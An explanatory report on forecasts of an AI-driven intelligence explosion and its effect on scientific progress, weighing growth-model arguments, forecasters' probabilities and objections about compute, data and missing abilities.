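The date for year-long tasks shifts by more than two years depending on which trend is used. All these dates are for self-contained tasks with automatic scoring, unlike much of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of about three hours on real work. On the four-month trend, a leading model would have had a horizon of about 38 hours on METR's test by then, roughly 13 times as long.

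In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from figures like these that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do. A constant gap would be only a small problem for the argument, because if real work always lags the test by a factor of 13, then at a doubling every four months it is only about 15 months behind. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, and if that continues, the dates in the table are a poor guide to when AI could take over research.

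### How progress could feed on itself

AI that could do year-long research tasks would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion. That also depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, which Good's argument left out. A simple model, of a kind that economists use to study research, makes this exact. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a given amount of compute, and let E be research effort. Then

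growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, but if λ is 0.5 it makes the pace only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, E can rise in step with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three go as follows:

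| λ − β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total for a 16-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 31 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |
| −0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | 87 months |

In the top row, each doubling is so much shorter than the last that an unlimited number would fit into 41 months. That is impossible in reality, so something the model leaves out, such as a limit on how efficient software can be, must eventually stop the process. Superintelligence arrives this way only if AI reaches it before the process stops. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

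The model favors the argument by leaving out limits on compute. Research also needs chips to run experiments, and their supply doesn't automatically grow as software improves.

Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from past data. If software improved at a steady rate while effort grew, the extra effort must have just made up for the growing difficulty. In the model, this means that

λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of effort

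If software doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years, the ratio of software doublings to effort doublings would be 2, and handing the research over to AI would make progress accelerate. If effort had to double every six months to produce the same improvement, the ratio would be 0.5 and progress would slow down. The ratio is hard to estimate because effort combines people, talent and compute, and companies publish little about any of them.

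According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also showed that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. In the model above, ideas getting harder to find means that β is greater than zero, which makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. If β were 0.3 and λ were 0.8, for example, progress would still follow the top row of the table.

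Other models support an intelligence explosion much more strongly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. The results depend heavily on the returns to research that the modellers assume.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to accept the argument in autumn 2026, after seeing what AI did in mathematics. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen in 2027.

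Patel begins with how quickly AI models improved at mathematics. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems in a high school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had tried very hard to solve. Then an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

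The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI is automating proof, but that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this, but reasons that if AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, it may not need them to do a great deal of AI research either.

He thinks the missing abilities matter even less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a proof of an obscure conjecture is valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to. But an AI company can use a training recipe that makes its models better without knowing why it works. So working through a long list of possible improvements could be an excellent way to do AI research, even though it would be a poor way to do mathematics.

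Patel's example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention, the transformer's central mechanism, as a way to train models in parallel and carry information across long passages of text. Patel thinks AI is especially good at finding such overlooked combinations because it is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many neighbouring fields.

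The comparison with mathematics is weakest on checking results. A proof checker gives a definite answer with little computation, but researchers have to train a model to check a training recipe, and a recipe that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Favaro and Clark describe an experiment in which Claude agents did far better than two human researchers on an AI safety problem, but the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. If that happens often, AI companies will have to run expensive tests on many of the agents' ideas to find out which ones work.

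In the second stage of Patel's argument, automated research produces so much progress in one year that AI catches up with the best experts in every field. Success in mathematics is much weaker evidence for this stage. It might show that AI can find improvements, but not whether each improvement makes the next come sooner, which depends on λ and β.

### *AI 2027* and the forecasts that followed it

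*AI 2027* presents the same argument as a story. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Such a detailed story is bound to be wrong in places, and the whole sequence is less likely than any single part, but the detail lets readers see which step they doubt. For instance, someone might accept that AI will write all the code by a certain month without believing that superintelligence will follow within the year.

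In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence sometime between late 2027 and mid-2029. They became much more bullish in November, after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lifland and colleagues call the biggest single reason for their new forecast. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and attributed most of the increase to AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is now speeding up AI research as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

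The report contradicted their own model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. They responded with simpler forecasts of when the Superhuman AI Researcher, their milestone for automating AI research, would arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high, give mid-2028.

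They also used the old model but kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In those futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they instead required a match with their smaller estimate for May, a 1.2-fold speed-up. This method relies on futures that were very unlikely under the model, but the surprising speed-up might instead mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues have looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

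Another of their forecasts uses a toy model by Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion. The two sides disagree mostly about whether it can.

The simple forecasts agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because several rely on the same few sources, METR's report and Anthropic's own figures. If those sources overstate how much AI is helping, several of the forecast dates are too early for the same reason.

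### The chances that forecasters give

The argument requires several steps to hold, so even someone who finds each one likely may doubt the conclusion. In a discussion Patel hosted on November 27 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Kokotajlo said full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. He also thought it more likely than not that progress would then accelerate a lot. If those chances were 55% and 70%, for example, the chance of both happening would be only 39%. Allowing another year or two raises the odds, and Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He expects present weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data, to "melt away" once progress speeds up.

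Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who took the other side, gives the same event about 20%. He mainly doubts the feedback loop. Better and better AIs would have to keep finding large improvements with fixed compute and roughly fixed data, and get very far before progress stalled. He doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident of that, and his median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that a 20% chance was reason enough to plan for the event.

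The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano holds a view closer to Kokotajlo's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, by which he means AI much better than people at almost everything, within one year if developers do not slow down. He reasons that automation increases both the amount and the quality of the labour that goes into AI research, so progress could speed up very quickly.

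Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless developers act to slow down, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027. He is also puzzled that METR's report changed so many minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they were working faster.

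Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures and say which they think is most likely, but they give no probabilities. In one, the trend stalls because good research judgement turns out to need a new idea or because chips and electricity run short. They consider this unlikely, since every ability they can measure has followed the same curve and they haven't seen it bend. In another, AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. They think things are probably heading this way, which makes them more cautious than the AI Futures Project. However, their data end in the second quarter of 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei described in September.

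The remaining future that Favaro and Clark describe is the only one in which AI designs its own successors. The pace depends on compute and the discovery of more efficient methods. They consider this future plausible, and they expect that the skills of an AI able to do all of AI research would carry over to the rest of science, where it could begin to transform other fields.

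## The case that superintelligence would greatly speed up discovery

People who expect superintelligence to speed up science greatly accept that a superintelligent chemist would still have to wait for a reaction to finish, but they think a shortage of good thinking holds science back more than waiting does. Dario Amodei bases his argument for this on the history of biology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, base theirs on the amount of thinking AI could supply.

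### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics, meaning the extra output from one more unit of something. For example, another pilot helps an air force a lot if it has idle planes, but hardly at all if it has none to spare. Amodei doesn't believe superintelligence would solve every problem within days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run. He finds it just as implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

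He lists five things that could hold progress back once intelligence is plentiful:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some questions lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and being smarter might not help them much.
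- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Small measurement errors grow exponentially, so even a vastly more powerful computer can see only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

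Amodei expects most of these constraints to matter less over time. AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help physicists build a bigger accelerator. Science would then speed up modestly at first and more later. Human constraints may be the exception. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* points out that people have for decades had creative ideas for reforming American healthcare and defence procurement. The political will is missing, and it isn't obvious that intelligence can supply it.

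### Why biology might go ten times as fast

Biologists often object that AI can analyse data but can't produce more of it or improve it. Amodei replies that powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments and inventing new ways to measure things. It would run the experiments by controlling laboratory robots or by directing human staff, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students.

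His estimate depends mostly on the new methods. He thinks biology gets roughly one major discovery a year, often a broad tool for measuring living things or intervening in them, and that together these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Examples include CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it. Tools like these speed up many other projects at once.

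Amodei believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than random searching. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often started out cheap and unpromising, so money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

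This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from looking back at successes. A scientist who makes one big discovery attracts money, students and equipment, which would make a second more likely even if the first had been luck. The delay over CRISPR also looks worse in hindsight. Biologists in 1990 knew many odd facts about bacteria and could not tell which would matter. An AI that could follow up all of them would probably do better, but each would need some laboratory work.

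If Amodei is right, major discoveries will go from one a year to ten, and 5 to 10 years will produce the same number as 50 to 100 years would at today's rate. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He expects it to include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases and a lifespan of about 150 years, though he notes that it may not be possible to confirm within the decade that lifespans had doubled. He seems to expect more than a century of progress on cancer. Death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would cut them by 87% over 100 years. Amodei thinks cuts of 95% or more are possible, which would take almost 150 years at the current rate.

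### Why not a hundred times as fast

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, though both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up. He thinks some delay is unavoidable because researchers have to repeat a cycle of running experiments, building equipment and learning from the results some minimum number of times. If that takes four years, no amount of intelligence can fit a century's progress into one year. But AI could follow thousands of lines of research during the same four years, so the total progress might still be enormous. He allows about a year for getting a drug that clearly works through trials and approval.

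Some readers find this too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* saw no argument for AI progress stopping at the level of the best humans instead of going much further. Amodei had partly answered this in a footnote. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but that each gain in intelligence will do less for science as the other limits become more important.

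In December 2026, Sam Altman forecast 100 to 1,000 years of progress in a single year, which is the kind of forecast Amodei doubts. EconoTimes reported that the mechanism Altman described was teams of up to 10,000 AI agents. Such teams can do more work in parallel, but they don't shorten an experiment or remove the need to do one after another. Altman himself named computing power, institutions and drug approval as limits. In October he had also mentioned one of Amodei's limits, the need for real-world data. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* reports him saying that AI might identify new materials if it had enough of that data as well as computing power.

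Altman used to describe a much smaller speedup. Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge in technological breakthroughs* quotes him as saying that if science went three or perhaps ten times as fast, it would feel to him as if superintelligence had arrived. Amodei's estimate is also tenfold.

### How much research AI could do

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't need AI to be cleverer than people. They start from parity, the point at which AI contributes as much research as all human researchers put together, and ask what happens next. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort would grow 25-fold:

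10 (models become cheaper to run) × 2.5 (more chips to run them on) = 25

The factor of 10 comes from training. Each year developers use about 4.5 times as much compute to train leading models, and better methods make that compute about three times as effective, so effective compute grows more than tenfold. Developers can use that gain to make a model of a given ability cheaper to run. Price data are consistent with this. When GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, it cost $20 to process a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04, one five-hundredth as much.

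This input is less certain than it looks. A scaling rule in one of the paper's footnotes implies that halving a language model's running costs takes four times the effective training compute. A tenfold gain in effective training compute would therefore cut running costs only about threefold, and growth would be 8-fold instead of 25-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe 25-fold growth as 600 times faster than 4% growth, because they compare a 2,400% increase with a 4% increase. Measured in doublings, it is about 80 times faster. Both comparisons leave out the better tools that human researchers also get every year. Still, even eightfold growth is far more than 4%.

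Suppose there are 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts, and about ten million human researchers. If the number of AI researchers grew 25-fold a year, it would match the number of human researchers in 17 months. If it grew fivefold a year, that would take just under three years.

For the decade after parity, the paper has two scenarios. In the conservative one, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and AI research does not feed on itself. The annual growth factors are:

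| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | No growth | 2 |
| Efficiency of methods | 2.5 | 5 |
| Compute for running models | 2 | 2.5 |
| AI research effort | 5 | 25 |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

A later passage in the paper gives the conservative total as ten billion, but the inputs multiply to ten million.

### From research effort to progress

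To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same equation that describes AI software improving itself, except that A is now the technology of the whole economy and E is all research effort:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

They set λ at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. They set β at 2.4, which means that ideas get much harder to find as technology advances. Both values come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With research effort growing by 4% a year, technology then improves by

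0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

Fitting a century of progress into a decade means going ten times as fast. Reaching that speed takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times the effort. As ideas get harder to find, maintaining it takes another 40% each year, or 29 times as much over ten years. Together, these require about a 620-fold increase in effort. If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it has to double every year, or rise about 1,000-fold over the decade. In the conservative scenario, effort rises ten million-fold, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress.

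The same equation suggests why Altman calls computing power the bottleneck. A hundredfold speed-up would take about 460 times today's research effort, equivalent to 4.6 billion researchers. A thousandfold speed-up would take 10,000 times the effort, or 100 billion researchers. Both figures assume that ideas don't get harder to find.

The calculation so far treats research as pure thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version that gives thinking a weight of 70% and physical work and equipment a weight of 30%, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, they allow that thinking may have to increase 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

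Another footnote, which credits Phil Trammell with the point, has a harsher version. As researchers multiply, they run out of tasks that they can do in parallel, and each tenfold increase in effort adds only the same fixed amount of speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is then no longer clear. Solving the equations for the conservative scenario gives:

| How research responds to more thinking | Progress in ten years |
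|---|---|
| Only thinking matters | About 280 years |
| Physical work matters too and does not grow | About 170 years |
| Each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount of speed | About 70 years |

The top figure is slightly below their own, but the difference matters little. The bottom one would be lower still if it allowed for ideas getting harder to find. Even 70 years of progress in ten would be a huge change, though less than a century in a decade. We can't tell from past data which row is right, because the number of researchers has grown only about 20-fold since 1930, and the calculation extends the pattern from that period to a ten-million-fold increase.

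### Simulations, laboratories and robots

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to do more with limited laboratory space, including simulating experiments instead of running them. This already works in some fields. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it did in one year what would have taken 80 years with laboratory methods. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, and experiments can reveal details that matter for drugs but are missing from a predicted shape. Amodei hopes for simulations good enough to predict how a drug will behave in people, which would be much harder.

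AI could also choose experiments better. If laboratory time were scarce, it would be worth putting the equivalent of millions of years of human work into planning the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Amodei expects AI to learn more from a first round of experiments, so that the second round can focus on the key questions. Current models can already do some of this by suggesting experiments and analysing data.

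In an automated laboratory, AI would decide what to test, machines would run the tests, and the results would feed straight into the next round, day and night. Large laboratories have long used robots to move liquids and load instruments, and as of 2026 some automated laboratories can make and test materials with little human help. None can do the full range of a biologist's practical work. Automation could shorten the gaps between experiments and let more of them run at once, but it would not shorten a two-week cell culture.

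People could fill some of the gap at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect workers to move into running experiments, perhaps with AI managing them, before robots take over. General-purpose robots are not ready for that. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared their dexterity to that of an extremely drunk person and said the best humanoid ones cost about $100,000. According to 龙, Altman said in July 2026 that robots were two to three years from a mass-market moment like ChatGPT's.

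Robots could get much cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total production has doubled. If robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold rise in total production would bring their price down to about $2,500. Cheaper robots could help build more laboratories and factories. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, automated factories use three-quarters of their capacity to build more factories, so their number doubles about every two and a half years and grows 16-fold in a decade. That would be extraordinary growth for industry, but tiny compared with a ten million-fold increase in thinking, so a shortage of physical work would probably still limit science.

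### What the case has to assume

To speed up discovery greatly, AI has to replace researchers, not just help them. In June 2025 Altman wrote that some scientists already said they were two or three times more productive with AI. If AI tripled every scientist's productivity, the equation implies that science would go about 2.3 times as fast, and the gain would fade as ideas got harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse get their large numbers only by assuming that AI researchers keep multiplying after parity. They also assume that companies keep using the same share of their computing power for research, although paying customers also want that computing power.

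Amodei's "country of geniuses" would increase research effort by less than the 1,000-fold over the decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation calls for. Five million copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed would do the work of 50 to 500 million people, which is 5 to 50 times the number of researchers in the world. For Amodei's forecast to hold, the copies would therefore have to contribute far more than average researchers, keep multiplying, or concentrate on biology. Biology would also need to have hundreds of major discoveries within reach, as he believes it does.

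MacAskill and Moorhouse count progress as an average across fields, so they think a century of progress in a decade could come from mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments, even if medicine stood still. Such rapid progress may be under way in theoretical computer science. One of OpenAI's results apparently disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain problems are to compute, which many other results had assumed. Thore Husfeldt of the IT University of Copenhagen says that AI results wipe out many people's current projects every week or two, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*. But an average can mislead. People waiting for a cure would gain little from progress in mathematics. And when a field's products become very cheap, people may spend a smaller share of their money on them,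 so its progress adds less to the economy as a whole.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if developers keep scaling up AI and don't collectively agree to slow down. The decade would begin soon after parity, whenever that comes, though they say the effects could lag by a few years.

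## The case that superintelligence is further away

Most people who expect superintelligence after 2030 accept that AI is improving quickly and already helps with AI research. They doubt that this help can build on itself fast enough to produce superintelligence in a year or two. Some think the process will run short of physical inputs, mainly chips and electricity. Others think today's models lack abilities that more training of the same kind won't give them.

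### Waiting for chips

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI can do expert AI research at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. But testing an idea for a better model usually means training a model, and having more researchers doesn't provide more chips to train it on. If the tests have to be large, most of the AI researchers will spend their time waiting for chips.

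The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to researchers' wages. If σ is 2, a company will use four times as much compute per researcher, because compute can do much of what researchers did. If σ is 0.5, it will use only about 1.4 times as much. If σ is zero, it will use the same amount per researcher as before, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and has no use for more.

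Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and research labour L in a standard formula, where γ (gamma) is the weight on compute:

research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, extra AI researchers multiply research effort as follows:

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
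|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times the effort | 3,200 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

When σ is below one, adding researchers can raise the company's effort only up to a limit. An intelligence explosion from software alone would then require ideas to get so much easier to find as software improves that human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

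Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Those trends alone give a σ of 2.58, easily high enough that an intelligence explosion would be possible. But leading models also grew much larger over those years, so a test near full size took far more compute. When they counted how many such tests a company could run, σ was −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero.

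Neither figure is reliable. Both come from 27 data points and assume that research always used a third as much compute as training, a ratio taken from a press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending. If the true ratio changed over the decade, the lower estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for 2024, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. The higher figure fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu priced compute another way, and a value below one implies a bottleneck.

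The best reply is that companies can test ideas at a smaller scale. If a test a thousandth of the size gives the right answer, they can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed reduction in test size only raises the limit. To remove the limit, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller tests. Chan and colleagues consider better extrapolation from small tests plausible, since researchers can already draw some conclusions from very small models, but they call the evidence on compute mixed.

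Training a large model can also take three months or more, which allows at most four generations a year if each has to start from scratch after the last is finished. Developers can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, though nobody knows how much they can gain this way.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI already contributes enough to its own improvement to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall score for AI models, and estimated that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. Software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so a 4.5-point gain has to roughly double research effort for efficiency to double again at the same pace. Each point therefore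 has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at around 9% per point, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. In their model, a loop of that strength makes software improve a little more than twice as fast as it otherwise would, but the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. They think the gain per point has been rising, though, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

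The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop is much further from the threshold and would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach it. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough. Chan and colleagues, however, cite estimates that the return to research effort is between 1.2 and 1.9, where anything above 1 means that progress accelerates after full automation. If the return stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast within about a year and a half. These forecasts differ mostly because the forecasters make different assumptions about how much work people still do and leave out different bottlenecks.

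AI could also set off a burst of progress that then stops. As with Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two equally costly stages of training, the total cost can never fall by more than half. Some improvements also have natural limits. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. An outside observer could easily mistake the start of a burst for the start of an intelligence explosion.

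### Power, money and data

The supply of AI chips has grown so fast partly because factories could switch from making other chips. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, they were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. Another 1,000-fold increase by late 2030 would be much harder, because factories that have switched to AI chips can't switch again, and new factories and power stations take years to build.

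Money is another limit. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are already spending a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. An industry that spent 1% of a country's output and tripled its spending every year would reach 81% in four years, so such growth has to slow down. Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues put that revenue growth at around threefold a year. But investors still pay for most of the spending, so how fast it grows depends on what they expect.

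These limits are a weaker objection to forecasts of an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, driven by software running on chips that companies already have. If that explosion doesn't happen, the limits matter much more, because AI would then have to keep improving through the 2030s on inputs that grow more slowly.

Data may run short sooner than chips. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that text from the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers can make their own data by having a model produce many problems and answers and using a checker to keep the good ones. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this works because checking an answer is easier than finding it. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment. AI might therefore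 become superhuman at improving software but stay mediocre at work where good data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and it could happen without superintelligence as this report defines it.

### Abilities that today's models lack

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers large language models a dead end, as he explained in July (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In September he told an audience in Paris that they are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). His company, AMI Labs, is instead building "world models". He wants these to form an internal picture of their surroundings and anticipate how it will change, not just predict the next word. In the headline of an October interview, he calls Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI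 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

In 2026, Gary Marcus has mostly questioned whether models are reliable, as in his criticism of Musk's forecast. Demis Hassabis also thinks models lack important abilities, such as continuous learning, but his forecast of AGI within two to three years implies that he expects researchers to develop them soon.

Some older arguments about what language models could never do have failed. In 2023 talks, LeCun argued that long answers would inevitably go wrong because every word carries a small risk of an error that the model can't undo. If the risk were 0.1% per word, an answer of 1,000 words would be right 37% of the time and one of 10,000 words almost never. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which took vastly more than 10,000 words of reasoning. LeCun's arithmetic was right, but models can correct many of their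 mistakes, and proof checkers catch others. Marcus declared in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", but progress continued. He had also recommended combining neural networks with more traditional software, however, and today's agents rely heavily on programs and proof checkers.

LeCun's present objection may hold up better, since robots are still far behind people, but it is less clear that this gap would delay superintelligence. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so an AI could become excellent at it without understanding how a kitchen works, and might then discover the design LeCun is looking for. Noahpinion goes further and argues that even robotics looks solvable with the kind of AI that powers today's models.

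Models' difficulty learning on the job is harder to dismiss. A new employee picks up a company's habits and remembers last month's mistakes, but Naam notes that even the most powerful models struggle to learn reliably from ongoing experience. In a February 2026 interview that Mowshowitz paraphrases in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said this gap was an interesting puzzle that probably would not matter, because what a model learns from the material in front of it falls somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%, and named tasks that are hard to check as one of his remaining worries.

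The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating research tasks will automate research. He thinks AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people to do the essential work between tasks that is hard to specify. He points to software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code. These companies still need people, and they release software moderately faster than before.

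Whether such leftover work slows progress depends on how fast it shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with a number μ (mu). Each 1% improvement in AI technology cuts the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ%. Halving that share takes a fourfold improvement in AI technology if μ is 0.5, and a twofold improvement if μ is 1. Chan and colleagues also find that fast enough automation could overcome this bottleneck in principle, but they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Narayanan in effect predicts that some will stay so for a long time.

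### Patel's replies to his critics

After publishing his case for superintelligence by 2030, Dwarkesh Patel answered several objections from readers on November 24 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). The first came from a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel largely agreed. He thinks current AIs are worse than people at almost everything, and has long argued that they are less productive because they can't learn on the job. He said GPT-6 can't be his video editor, even though it can solve a Millennium Prize problem.

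Patel's forecast depends only on AI becoming very good at AI research, not on GPT-6 being good at ordinary jobs. He considers GPT-6 a narrow system too, yet it is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between those two models. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so he is forecasting that AI will improve about six times as fast as it has since then.

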